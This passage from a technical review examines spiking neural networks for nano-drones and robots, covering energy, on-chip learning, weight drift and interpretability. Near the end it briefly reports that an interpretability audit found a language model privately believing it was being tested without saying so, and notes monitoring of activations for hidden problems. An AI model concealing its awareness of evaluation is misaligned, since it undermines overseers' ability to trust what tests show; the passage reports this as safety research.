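On a nano-drone, the weight of the computing hardware matters more than the energy it uses. *A 64mW DNN-based Visual Navigation Engine for Autonomous Nano-Drones* (2018) reports a flight time of about 440 seconds without the navigation board, 350 seconds with the board on the drone but switched off, and 340 seconds with the network running. Carrying the board therefore shortened the flight by about 90 seconds, and running the network shortened it by another 10. Zango and Lan give the weight of such a board as 4.4 grams,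 so each gram shortened the flight by about 20 seconds. At that rate, half a gram of additional hardware would cancel the 10 seconds gained by eliminating the network's energy use.

A better argument for efficient chips is that they would let a drone do more within the same power limit. Zango and Lan put the budget for computing and other electronics on the smallest drones at 100 to 200 milliwatts, too little for detailed visual mapping. A more efficient chip could run a larger network without shortening the flight. But conventional processors can also fit within that budget. GAP8, a low-power processor with eight small cores for parallel work, runs a dense vision network at up to 135 frames a second on 86 milliwatts, which is less than the lowest published static power of a Loihi 2 chip.

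### Where lower power would matter

Energy-efficient chips matter more in machines whose motors don't run all the time. A drone that lands on a roof to watch for movement needs no power to stay up, so sensing and computing use most of its energy. The Crazyflie's battery holds about 3,200 joules, which could run GAP8 at 86 milliwatts for about 10 hours. Speck, the chip that combines an event camera with a spiking processor, could run for about 59 hours at 15 milliwatts, or 53 days at 0.7 milliwatts if little happened in view. These figures ignore the rest of the electronics and any sleep mode on GAP8, but low static power and sparse events would together extend the running time enough to change what the device can do.

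The insect-scale RoboBee weighs about 80 milligrams and, as Zango and Lan note, has historically needed a tether because of its power limits. The 4.4-gram navigation board weighs as much as about 55 RoboBees. A controller for a robot this small has to be tiny as well as efficient, which favours putting the sensor, memory and processor on one chip. Neuromorphic designs might do this well, but so might a dedicated chip for a small dense network.

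Stewart and colleagues argue for neuromorphic control in space because a robot there doesn't have to hold itself up, and power, launch mass and radiation-resistant processors are all scarce. They suggest that a neuromorphic controller could have helped past missions such as NASA's Kepler telescope, whose reaction wheels degraded early, by learning to use the wheels more gently. That benefit would come from the learned policy rather than the chip, though, and a policy as small as Astrobee's can run on an ordinary embedded processor. The energy argument is stronger for a spacecraft that processes images continuously, because the network is larger and the computer is always on. The neuromorphic chip would also have to survive the radiation.

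## Data efficiency and learning on the chip

The claim that spiking networks learn efficiently can mean that they need fewer training examples, that each learning step uses less energy, or that they can keep learning after deployment. Experiments support the claims about energy and continued learning, at least for small networks on neuromorphic chips, but spiking controllers seem to need about as much training data as dense ones, or more. Continued learning matters most for safety because it changes the network after engineers have tested it.

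### Training from scratch

One learner is more sample-efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less data. In reinforcement learning, the data are the controller's attempts at the task. Hunter, Shuvo and Roy (2026), in *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control*, gave spiking and dense controllers up to 1,200 attempts each to learn to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. In their training method, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and others, the critics, judge them. They made only the actor spiking because the critics are not used after training. They trained ten controllers of each kind at each of four network sizes and counted how many solved the task.

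| Neurons per hidden layer | Solved, spiking | Solved, dense | Training time, spiking | Training time, dense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 70% | 80% | 54 min | 24 min |
| 200 | 60% | 80% | 80 min | 23 min |
| 128 | 70% | 60% | 66 min | 26 min |
| 64 | 10% | 10% | 44 min | 10 min |

The rewards did not differ significantly at any size. Results varied so much between runs that ten runs could easily miss a moderate difference, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds of network are equal. But it gives no sign that spiking networks learn from less data. The spiking networks also took about three times as long to train, probably because an ordinary computer has to simulate their neurons step by step. Hunter and colleagues say they took about twice as long for the same number of attempts. Runs were also stopped if the reward hadn't improved for 100 attempts, so the rest of the gap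 may be because the spiking networks used more attempts. *Population-Coded Spiking Neural Networks for High-Dimensional Robotic Control* (2025) also reports that a spiking network learned more slowly and irregularly than a dense one, but had comparable success after extended training.

*Proxy Target* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result for spiking controllers. On five simulated control tasks, its spiking controller scored an average of 5.84% higher than a dense one. Most of that advantage comes from balancing a double pendulum, where the spiking controller did well in all five runs but the dense one's results varied widely. On the other four tasks, the average advantage is only 1.1%, with the spiking controller scoring higher on one and slightly lower on three.

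Xu and colleagues had to fix a problem in the training method to reach this performance. The method keeps a slowly changing copy of the actor so that the critics have a steady target to learn from. A small change in a dense network's weights changes its output only a little, but a spiking network's output can jump as spikes appear or disappear. Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the spiking copy with a dense network that learns to imitate the spiking actor. Without this replacement, the same kind of spiking controller scored 10.5% less than the dense controller. With it, the spiking controller can match a dense one's final performance, but it needed two kinds of dense network to learn.

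The Crazyflie controller from Van den Berghe and colleagues needed similar help. Its membrane potentials take half a second of flight to settle, and an untrained drone crashes too early to provide much useful data after that. A dense controller therefore flew the start of each run as a guide, and the spiking network learned partly by imitating it. Training took 15 times as many steps to reach a modest reward without the imitation, and the drone never learned to fly stably if the guide didn't fly the start of each run. The finished controller earned almost the same reward as a dense one (446 against 447). The step counts exclude the guide's training, however, so they aren't evidence of a saving in data.

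The same researchers also improved the surrogate gradient. A shallow surrogate slope lets more neurons learn from each error but makes the updates less accurate, and almost random in deep layers. These effects roughly cancelled out in supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning the randomness helped the controller explore. Starting with a shallow slope and steepening it as the reward rose took less than a quarter as many training epochs as using a fixed, steep slope. This is a large improvement over other ways of training spiking networks, but it isn't an advantage over dense networks.

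In *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2*, Stewart and colleagues say that a spiking network takes roughly ten times as long to train as a dense one, which is one reason they trained a dense network and converted it. One pass through the training data took 55 minutes with Intel's SLAYER software for spiking networks and 5 minutes with dense training. The network detects drones in video and doesn't control anything. Both methods used the same videos, so the tenfold difference is in computing time, not data. The dense network was also more accurate, but it had learned partly from a second network, which probably explains some of the gap.

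### Learning new objects on Loihi 2

Continual learning means learning from new data as it arrives, without retraining from scratch. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. When a network changes its weights to learn something new, it can lose an older skill that depended on the same weights.

*Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tests CLP-SNN, a continual learner that recognises objects by comparing them with stored examples, or prototypes. A conventional network first turns each video frame into 1,280 numbers that describe its content. Each prototype neuron on the chip stores one such list as its weights, and fires earlier the more closely a new frame matches that list. The first neuron to fire silences the others, and its label is the prediction. If no neuron fires in time, or the prediction is wrong, the chip copies the new frame's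 numbers into the weights of an unused neuron. Those weights never change again on the chip. A version that keeps adjusting its prototypes has so far run only in simulation.

The test used OpenLORIS, a set of videos for training robots to recognise objects in 40 categories. One "shot" is one video clip of each category, and the learner sees the frames once, in order, with labels. Each clip has 60 frames, so 25 shots give the learner 1,500 labelled frames per category. Accuracy was 55.4% after one shot and 90.0% after 25.

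| Method | Device | Accuracy, 25 shots | Time per learning step | Energy per learning step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLP-SNN | Loihi 2 | 90.0% | 0.33 ms | 0.05 mJ |
| CLP, the non-spiking original | Jetson GPU | 93.0% | 1.39 ms | 9.15 mJ |
| CLP | Jetson CPU | 93.0% | 0.54 ms | 3.52 mJ |
| Replay, which mixes in stored past examples | Jetson GPU | 90.8% | 2.41 ms | 17.04 mJ |
| SLDA, which also tracks how features vary together | Jetson GPU | 96.2% | 2.15 ms | 20.17 mJ |
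| Nearest class mean, one average per category | Jetson GPU | 84.5% | 1.60 ms | 11.02 mJ |

The reported 4.2 times lower latency and 183 times lower energy are relative to CLP on the GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano. The ratios are 1.6 and 70 relative to CLP on the Jetson's CPU, and 7.3 and 341 relative to Replay on the GPU. Every method learned from the same frames, and the spiking version was three points less accurate than the non-spiking original, so spikes didn't make better use of the data.

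Much of the energy saving comes from idle power, since about 8 of the 9.15 mJ the GPU uses is static energy. Loihi 2 still uses about 88 times less dynamic energy than the GPU and 32 times less than the CPU.

Sparse events don't explain the rest, because Loihi 2 performs more than six times as many operations per step as CLP does on the Jetson. Hajizada and colleagues attribute the chip's advantage to low-power circuits that work next to the memory holding the weights, and to avoiding the GPU's overhead for starting each small task. Running the learning phase once per frame instead of at all 20 time steps did make processing 5.6 times faster, but the methods on the Jetson also update only once per frame. Updating only the winning neuron saved no time, because the chip still reads every weight that learning can change.

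The energy and accuracy figures also come from networks of different sizes. The energy measurement used a network with room for 300 prototypes, but an emulation of the 25-shot test needed about 1,300. Scaling up the operation counts gives roughly 0.08 mJ of dynamic energy instead of 0.013 mJ. That is still about one-fourteenth of the energy the GPU used for CLP, if the GPU's energy use stays the same.

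### The frozen feature extractor

The 1,280 numbers come from EfficientNet-B0, a dense network pretrained on more than a million labelled photographs from ImageNet. It runs on a conventional GPU, and its weights stay frozen throughout the experiment.

All the methods start from these features. Nearest class mean, which only averages them, reaches 84.5%, so a very simple learner with the same extractor achieves most of the 90% accuracy. Hajizada and colleagues didn't test a system without a pre-trained extractor, so the extractor's exact contribution is unknown. Their experiment shows that a final layer on Loihi 2 can learn new objects quickly once another network has learned visual features from a large dataset, but not that a spiking network can learn such features from a few videos.

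The energy figures leave out the extractor as well. On the Jetson, an 8-bit version of the extractor uses 6.7 mJ of dynamic energy per frame, and the CLP learning step adds 1.15 mJ. Moving only the learning step to Loihi 2 would cut the total by 15%, from 7.85 to about 6.71 mJ, not counting the energy needed to send data between the chips. Compared with Replay, the saving would be about a third. A controller that reads a dozen numbers, like the one for Astrobee, wouldn't need an extractor, so efficient learning steps could matter more there.

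### What learning does to a tested controller

If a controller keeps learning after engineers have approved it, its weights drift from the approved version, and the old test results may no longer apply. The controller adapts through this drift, so it isn't a malfunction, but it may create new legal duties.

Ordinary training improves one overall measure that engineers can check, such as the average distance from a planned path. A local rule isn't guaranteed to improve any such measure. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, for instance, adjusts connections according to the order in which neurons fire, whether or not this makes the drone fly better. According to *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025), research on spiking control has traditionally leaned towards local plasticity and online adaptation, so this concern applies to a substantial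 part of the field.

Some local rules are more closely connected to an overall goal. Haag, Metzner and colleagues (2026) trained a partly analog chip with feedback signals and matched gradient-based training on two small classification tasks (*Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks*). *FireFly-P* (2026) describes a robot controller whose developers optimise the learning rule, then let it adjust the weights continuously during operation. Engineers have to test such a rule under many conditions, since no single set of weights represents the controller.

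Small details of a local rule can decide whether the weights stay within reasonable limits. The adaptive version of CLP-SNN is meant to keep each prototype's list of weights, $w$, at a length of one. No single connection has access to the whole list, so the rule has to control the length indirectly:

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r\,x - \kappa\,y\,w)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is its similarity to the prototype, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $r$ is +1 after a correct prediction and −1 after a wrong one. The second term controls the length. A direct derivation gives $\kappa = r$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.8, any existing error in the squared length then shrinks by about 16% after a correct prediction but grows by about 16% after a wrong one. Hajizada and colleagues avoid this growth by using $\kappa = 1$ in both cases. Tests in which nearly all predictions were correct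 could easily have failed to reveal the problem.

They also measured forgetting as the drop from a category's highest accuracy to its final accuracy. In the one-shot test, the average drop was 65 percentage points for a network that simply kept updating its last layer and 13 points for CLP-SNN. Part of each drop occurs because choosing among 40 categories is harder than choosing among a few. But the chip version can also lose old skills without any change to its old weights. A new prototype for a mug may fire before an old one for a cup, even on frames the old one used to classify correctly. An overseer who only checked that the approved weights were intact would miss this loss.

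### A worn motor and a faulty sensor

As a simple example, suppose a drone's controller has one weight, $w$, and should produce a thrust of 1. It sends $w$ as its command, and the motor produces a thrust of $g w$, where $g$ is 1 for a new motor. A sensor reports the thrust as $m$. After each command, the controller applies the rule

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.5\,(1 - m).$$

| Situation | Weight | Reported thrust | Actual thrust |
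| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New motor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Worn motor ($g = 0.8$), after adapting | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Worn motor and a sensor that reads 20% low, after adapting | 1.56 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| New motor and repaired sensor, before adapting | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

When the motor wears, reported thrust falls to 0.8. The weight rises to 1.10, then 1.16, and eventually settles at 1.25, which restores the correct thrust. When the sensor later fails, reported thrust again falls from 1 to 0.8. The rule responds in the same way, but this time it makes actual thrust 25% too high. Because the reported error returns to zero, a monitor that relied on this sensor would not detect the fault.

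If a mechanic then replaces both parts, the drone starts its next flight with 56% too much thrust, because the controller has lost the weight that suited a healthy drone.

An ordinary non-spiking controller that corrects for accumulated errors would be vulnerable to the same sensor fault. But in a larger network, one weight may affect several manoeuvres, so a correction learned while hovering could also change how the drone lands. Keeping the weight at 1 would avoid the sensor problem in this example, but the drone would have 20% too little thrust once the motor wears.

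### Switching off, bounding and confining learning

Engineers can prevent weight drift by switching learning off before deployment or allowing it only during maintenance, when they can test the new weights before the next flight. They can also save the approved weights and restore them later.

Another option is to limit how far the weights can move. In the example, a limit of 30% around the approved weight lets the controller compensate for the worn motor. If the sensor is also faulty, the weight stops at 1.3 and actual thrust is only 4% too high. But if the sensor fails while the motor is new, the weight settles at 1.25, within the limit, and thrust is 25% too high. The limit caps the total change, whether the adaptation is useful or harmful. To distinguish the two, the controller needs independent evidence, for example from an accelerometer.

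Engineers can also confine learning to one layer, as in CLP-SNN. Each change on the chip adds a prototype copied from one frame, so an engineer who logs the frames could trace a wrong prediction to its source and delete the prototype. Hajizada and colleagues also use a fixed random seed to break ties, and report that repeated runs reproduce the learning exactly. Both properties make the learner much easier to audit than one that changes every weight, but its frozen feature extractor can't adapt to a large change in the camera's images.

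Dense networks can also learn after deployment. In the same study, the four methods that ran on the Jetson updated themselves after every frame, and three of them were more accurate than CLP-SNN after 25 shots. Neuromorphic hardware mainly reduces the energy this kind of learning uses. At 200 learning steps a second, the measured dynamic energy comes to about 3 milliwatts on Loihi 2, compared with 82 on the Jetson's CPU and 230 on its GPU. Designers of small robots may therefore leave learning on where they would otherwise have fixed the weights, so efficient chips could make weight drift more common even though sparse spikes don't cause it.

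## Whether sparse spikes are easier to interpret

A controller with fixed weights can still act in ways its engineers don't understand. Optimists about spiking networks expect such behaviour to be easier to explain than in a dense network. When few neurons fire, there is little activity to examine, and each spike either happened or didn't, so an investigator should be able to trace a bad command back through the spikes to the sensor readings that caused it. Pessimists reply that a spike's meaning depends on when it arrives and on membrane potentials that a spike log doesn't record.

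Both sides rely mainly on argument. The few experiments are small and mostly involve networks that classify images, not controllers.

### Few active neurons, many meanings

Many spiking networks fire sparsely. Papadopouli (2026), in *Rare Events, Real Signals*, studied an image classifier whose neurons fired an average of 0.072 times per image. At that rate, a layer of 8,192 neurons still produces about 590 spikes per image for an investigator to explain. Sparse activity is also common in dense networks, where most activations can be zero.

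A more serious problem is that a neuron that rarely fires can still have several meanings. In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and a polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated features. Suppose four neurons in a drone's vision network signal six features, with a different pair of neurons spiking for each feature.

| Feature in view | Neurons that fire |
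| --- | --- |
| Stripes | 1 and 2 |
| Shadow | 1 and 3 |
| Person | 1 and 4 |
| Staircase | 2 and 3 |
| Doorway | 2 and 4 |
| Reflection | 3 and 4 |

A spike from neuron 1 could mean stripes, a shadow or a person. All four neurons fire when the drone sees stripes and a reflection together, and also when it sees a person on a staircase.

With 100 neurons, the same scheme could signal 4,950 features. Only 2% of the neurons would fire for any one feature, but each neuron would help signal 99 features. Firing would be much sparser than in the four-neuron network, yet each neuron would be much harder to interpret.

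Superposition means packing more features into a network than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes that there are far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Because few features are active at once, they seldom interfere with each other, so this kind of sparsity makes it easier for features to share neurons.

Neurons can mix features even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports a trained network that had fewer features than neurons but still used overlapping groups of neurons to represent them. There are many more ways to arrange overlapping groups than separate ones, so training is more likely to find an overlapping arrangement.

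A neuron can also appear to have a single meaning when it has none. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 result about the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. These inputs showed coherent patterns about as often for random combinations of neurons as for individual trained neurons. Finding that a spiking neuron's strongest responses are all to stripes is therefore only weak evidence that it detects stripes.

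Some researchers now think polysemantic neurons are less common than the field had believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a dense language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the numbers depend on what counts as one job.

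If he is right, that is good news for interpretability in general, but it gives spiking networks no special advantage. In an older image classifier, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Ordinary changes to the architecture, none involving spikes, raised the share to 99 or 100%. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for a spiking network.

### Following a spike back to its causes

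On a digital chip, anyone with the weights, inputs and starting state can recalculate exactly why a neuron fired. The same is true of an activation in a dense network. In both cases, the difficulty is finding an explanation short enough to be useful.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 and receives five spikes at once, each with a weight of 0.3. Its potential reaches 1.5 and it fires. If any one spike were removed, the potential would still reach 1.2, so no single spike was necessary. If each spike in turn had five causes, tracing them back four layers could lead to 625 spikes.

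To find which inputs matter in a dense network, investigators often calculate how much the output would change if each input changed slightly, and display these gradients as a heat map. In a spiking network, exact gradients are usually zero, so the software has to use surrogate gradients, as in training. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) applies an ordinary gradient map to a spiking network for fraud detection. Such a map describes a smoothed version of the network, and could miss an input that matters only because it pushes a neuron just past its threshold.

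### Heat maps from the gaps between spikes

Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*, tried to avoid gradients. They worked with VGG11, an image-recognition network with 11 layers of weights, trained on small photographs from the Tiny-ImageNet dataset. When they adapted a standard gradient method to this network, the approximation errors built up from layer to layer and the heat maps became blurred.

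Their alternative, the Spike Activation Map, relies on a finding from neuroscience that spikes in quick succession are more likely to make the next neuron fire. An earlier spike at time $t'$ contributes

$$e^{-\gamma\,|t-t'|}$$

to a neuron's score at time $t$, where $\gamma$ sets how fast the contribution fades. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a spike one step ago counts 0.61 and a spike three steps ago counts 0.22. Adding up the scores of all the neurons at each position gives a heat map for every time step.

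Kim and Panda report that these maps highlight the important part of a photograph without using its class label. They measured how much brightness varied across each map and found more variation in theirs than in the gradient maps. But this only measures contrast, and a map that highlighted the wrong region could have just as much. A more convincing test would be to cover the highlighted region and check whether the network's answer changes.

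The score also doesn't include the weights of a neuron's outgoing connections, so a neuron that fires rapidly but barely affects the output would still show up brightly. The map isn't tied to any class, so it can't be used to explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog". In a latency code with one spike per neuron, there are no gaps between spikes to measure.

The maps changed between time steps, even though the photograph stayed the same. This seems to support the pessimists, since a map from one moment could be misleading. But the network received each photograph as randomly generated spikes, with more spikes likely from brighter pixels, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

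Gradient-free methods haven't become common since then. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that only a few heat-map methods had been proposed for spiking systems.

### What a snapshot leaves out

Kashif and colleagues think heat maps are the wrong tool for neuromorphic systems. They say that even if auditors could correlate all the spikes, the result would keep changing and be "unintelligible in human time". They propose methods from the study of dynamical systems instead. Auditors would map the states a network tends to settle into, look for neurons that fire in rhythm, and measure how large a disturbance the network can absorb. Kashif and colleagues report no experiments comparing these methods with heat maps.

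Their description of millions of neurons and microsecond timing doesn't fit the controllers that have flown so far. The Delft group's drone runs about 28,800 spiking neurons at 200 steps a second. Storing one bit per neuron per step would take about 0.7 megabytes a second, less than many video recordings. The spiking Crazyflie controller, with 384 hidden neurons and 100 commands a second, would need about 5 kilobytes a second. Getting this data off a chip may be difficult, but its volume isn't what makes these controllers hard to understand.

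The argument about timing is stronger. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 and loses half its potential at each step. It receives spikes from sensor A with a weight of 0.9 and from sensor B with a weight of 0.5.

| Order of spikes | Potential after first spike | Potential after second spike | Fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 0.90 | 0.95 | no |
| B, then A | 0.50 | 1.15 | yes |

Each sensor sends one spike in both cases, so an investigator could not explain the difference by counting spikes alone. A neuron like this could help a drone tell which way a striped carpet is moving beneath it.

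An investigator who also recorded the membrane potentials could predict what the neuron would do next for any given input, but still might not be able to explain how it reached its present state. In this neuron, a potential of 0.4 could come from a spike with a weight of 0.4 in the current step or from one with a weight of 0.8 in the step before, and the investigator would need a record of earlier inputs to find out which.

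Any network with memory has this problem, including a recurrent dense network. But dense controllers can sometimes take past information as input, where an engineer can read it. The dense Crazyflie controllers, for example, received recent commands as input. The spiking controller kept such information in its membrane potentials, and nobody has published a way to read it from them.

### When tools for dense networks still apply

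Comparing a spiking network with its quantised twin helps to show where spikes make a difference. Under the conditions of the theorem by Yan and colleagues, a neuron's spike count matches an activation in the twin. This suggests that where spike counts carry the information, tools for dense networks should work about as well on a spiking network as on its twin, though nobody seems to have tested this.

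Such a spiking network would be neither easier nor harder to interpret than its non-spiking twin. An investigator could record the spike counts and treat them as activations. For example, they could change a neuron's count from three to zero and see whether the answer changed. Gradients would be inexact for both networks, because spiking and the twin's rounding both create steps. If a neuron in the twin responded to both cats and cars, the matching spiking neuron would too.

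Similarly, in sigma-delta networks, a researcher can add up a neuron's messages from the start of a run and study the total like any other activation.

It is safer to study the spiking or sigma-delta network directly than the dense network it came from, because real networks don't always meet the theorem's conditions and conversion can change behaviour. An explanation of the original Astrobee policy might not show why the converted version stopped so far from its goal.

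The inference doesn't cover latency codes, neurons that respond to the order of spikes, or controllers that keep their state from one command to the next. In those cases, investigators would need tools that account for time, and the pessimists' argument is stronger.

### Explaining digits with a logic solver

The strongest experimental evidence that sparse spikes are easier to interpret comes from small networks with simple weights. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Each network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and a single hidden layer of 8 to 128 neurons. Networks that distinguished three digits had weights limited to 0 and 1 and reached 92 to 95% test accuracy. Networks that distinguished all ten had weights limited to −1, 0 and 1 and reached 85 to 92%.

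Kar and colleagues turned each network into a set of logical rules. Each true-or-false variable represents whether a given neuron fires at a given time step, and a rule gives the earlier and current spikes that would make it fire. They proved that the rules describe the network's behaviour exactly.

They then searched for a set of pixels that guarantees the network's output. They started with all 784 pixel values at a chosen time step and tried removing them one at a time. After each removal, a program called a solver checked whether the remaining pixels still guaranteed the same output, whatever values the removed pixels took. If they didn't, the pixel was put back. No pixel in the final set can be removed without losing the guarantee, although a different set might be smaller.

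| Digits | Hidden neurons | Average search time | Pixels in explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 8 | 192 seconds | 98 |
| Three | 16 | 483 seconds | 214 |
| Three | 32 | 491 seconds | 164 |
| Ten | 32 | 1.0 hours | 280 |
| Ten | 64 | 0.78 hours | 432 |
| Ten | 128 | 0.27 hours | 437 |

These times are for a solver that can do whole-number arithmetic. The three-digit networks took 6 to 11 hours with purely logical rules, which have to list every combination of inputs that could reach the threshold.

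The explanations are better supported than a heat map. Covering part of an image tests one change, whereas the solver shows that no possible change to the other pixels would alter the result. But a person can't learn much about why the network classified the image as a 5 from a list of 437 pixels, more than half the image, or learn what any hidden neuron does.

Kar and colleagues compared their method with SHAP, a popular tool that scores each input by its average effect on the output in combination with other inputs. They counted a pixel as relevant if its score was above a threshold they chose. On average, 47% of the pixels SHAP marked as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer, so they couldn't have affected the output. This share fell from 57% with 10,000 samples to 37% with a million.

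This comparison is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. An exact SHAP score for an unconnected pixel would be zero, so these errors come from estimating the scores with too few samples. A higher threshold might have removed many of them. Anyone with access to the weights can also find the unconnected pixels without a solver.

The results support part of the optimists' argument, because logical rules suit events that either happen or don't. However, researchers had already used logic to explain binary networks that don't spike. Spikes add time, and explanations become much harder to find as the number of time steps grows. Kar and colleagues therefore avoided codes based on spike timing, which need more steps. They also left out the leak. Each explanation uses only the pixels from one time step, so it doesn't identify earlier inputs that raised a neuron's potential.

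A flight controller might be small enough for this method, since one of the landing networks had only 35 neurons. But a controller usually needs finer weights than −1, 0 and 1, and each command may depend on several seconds of earlier sensor readings.

### Groups of neurons that fire together

Papadopouli's team studied a much larger network, a spiking ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights. It sorted small photographs into 100 classes with 72% accuracy, using four time steps for each photograph. The team asked which neurons in one layer tend to fire at the same time as a given neuron in the next layer.

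They recorded roughly 8,000 neurons per layer while the network processed 10,000 images. To find which correlations were larger than chance, they randomly shifted the spike records in time and measured the correlations again. About 7 to 14% of the pairs in neighbouring layers passed this test, depending on the layers. That is very roughly 500 to 1,000 partners per neuron, before removing the negative correlations. A neuron's positively correlated partners form its "ensemble".

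A neuron usually stayed silent until about 16% of its ensemble fired together, and then its chance of firing rose steeply. Such large bursts were rare, but they carried the most reliable information about the image's class. For predicting whether a neuron would fire, knowing which members of the ensemble had fired was only slightly more useful than knowing how many had.

This counts against tracing a decision back through individual spikes. If the number of active partners matters more than which ones they are, no particular spike is likely to be the cause. But it may help an investigator who describes groups of neurons instead of individual ones, since one number could summarise the activity of hundreds of cells.

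The pattern doesn't hold for all neurons, though. To check that the results were stable across images, the team left out neurons whose firing didn't fit the expected curve well. In one middle layer, they left out 5,946 neurons, most of those recorded.

It is also unclear whether the ensembles cause the neurons they predict to fire. An ensemble can include neurons that have no direct connection to the neuron they predict, and these may fire with it only because both respond to the same thing in the image. When the team shuffled the weights within each layer, the characteristic responses disappeared. This shows that the ensembles depend on what the network learned, but shuffling damages the whole network, so it can't show that a particular ensemble makes a particular neuron fire. Testing that would require silencing the ensemble and leaving everything else alone. Papadopouli and her co-authors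 leave such experiments to future work.

### One isolated group per class

Designing a network for interpretation may be easier than interpreting it afterwards. In *The Neural Division of Labor*, Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026) gave each class its own group of neurons, or "expert". The experts all receive visual features from the same convolutional layers but have no connections to each other. If the network classifies an image as a shirt, the signal must have come through the shirt expert.

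They trained the network as a dense one and then converted it. For each image, the training loss is

$$\log(\text{total activity}) - \log(\text{activity in the correct expert}).$$

The loss is 0.22 when the correct expert has 80% of the activity and 2.30 when it has 10%. Training therefore pushes activity into the correct expert and out of the others.

Bazhenov and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, to compare this network with two others whose groups were fully connected. One used the same loss and the other a standard loss.

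| Network | Weights | Accuracy | Spike rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, standard loss | 539,000 | 91.67% | 37.7% |
| Fully connected, new loss | 539,000 | 91.68% | 3.5% |
| Isolated experts, new loss | 351,000 | 91.68% | 4.5% |

Isolating the experts did not reduce accuracy here. The table also shows why a low spike rate is a poor measure of interpretability. The connected network with the new loss fired slightly less than the isolated experts, but its signals could still cross between groups. Bazhenov and colleagues describe its activity as entangled, although they also call the remaining crosstalk minimal. The missing connections, rather than the low spike rate, let an investigator trace the answer to one expert.

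Knowing that the shirt expert fired adds little to knowing that the network answered "shirt". The investigator still has to find out what in the picture activated that expert, which depends partly on the layers that all the experts share. In the version for CIFAR-10, each expert has two layers of five neurons, so the connections within and out of the ten experts have only about 300 weights. Nearly all the other 350,000 weights are in the shared layers or in the connections from them to the experts.

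An expert is the only path to its own output, so no separate experiment is needed to confirm that it controls that answer. During training, Bazhenov and colleagues froze the experts for digits the network had already learned while it learned new ones. The network kept 80 to 90% accuracy on the old digits, compared with 20 to 30% for a standard network with nothing frozen. When they let the old experts change too, accuracy on the old digits fell to about 40% in one test. The experts therefore hold knowledge about their own digits, but these results don't explain individual decisions.

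The design would also be harder to use in a controller than in a classifier, because a classifier chooses one answer while a quadrotor needs all four motors for every manoeuvre. Engineers could assign separate experts to hovering, landing and avoiding obstacles, but a drone may have to do two of these at once.

Bazhenov and colleagues say that the timing of spikes makes interpretation "exceedingly difficult". Their own network mostly avoids this problem. It receives a constant image for 100 time steps and its weights come from a dense network, so it is close to the case where spike counts, rather than spike timing, carry the information.

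### Dense language models as a comparison

Researchers have put far more work into interpreting dense language models. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, review the main tools:

- A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. It doesn't show that the network uses that information.
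- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a larger number of features, few of which are active at once.
- Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another run, to test whether they cause a change in the output.

Their review focuses on transformers, including vision-language-action models, which can control robots. No published work seems to apply sparse autoencoders or activation patching to spiking networks, or any of the three tools to a spiking robot controller. The classifiers that Papadopouli's team used are similar to probes, but they predicted the firing of other neurons rather than testing for a concept such as "the floor is moving left".

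Even with these tools, nobody can fully explain a large dense model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of completely understanding how models work, which has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigating why models misbehave and monitoring their activations for problems that don't appear in their written reasoning. Lindsey says this monitoring is becoming more urgent because newer models are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and co-authors, December 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems.

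However, more limited tools have already been useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

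This tool wouldn't transfer directly to a drone controller, spiking or dense, because it starts from copies of the model under study, and a drone controller can't produce text. But a controller is so much smaller that an investigator could run much simpler experiments on every neuron, such as silencing each of the Crazyflie controller's 384 hidden neurons in turn in simulation to see how the flight changes.

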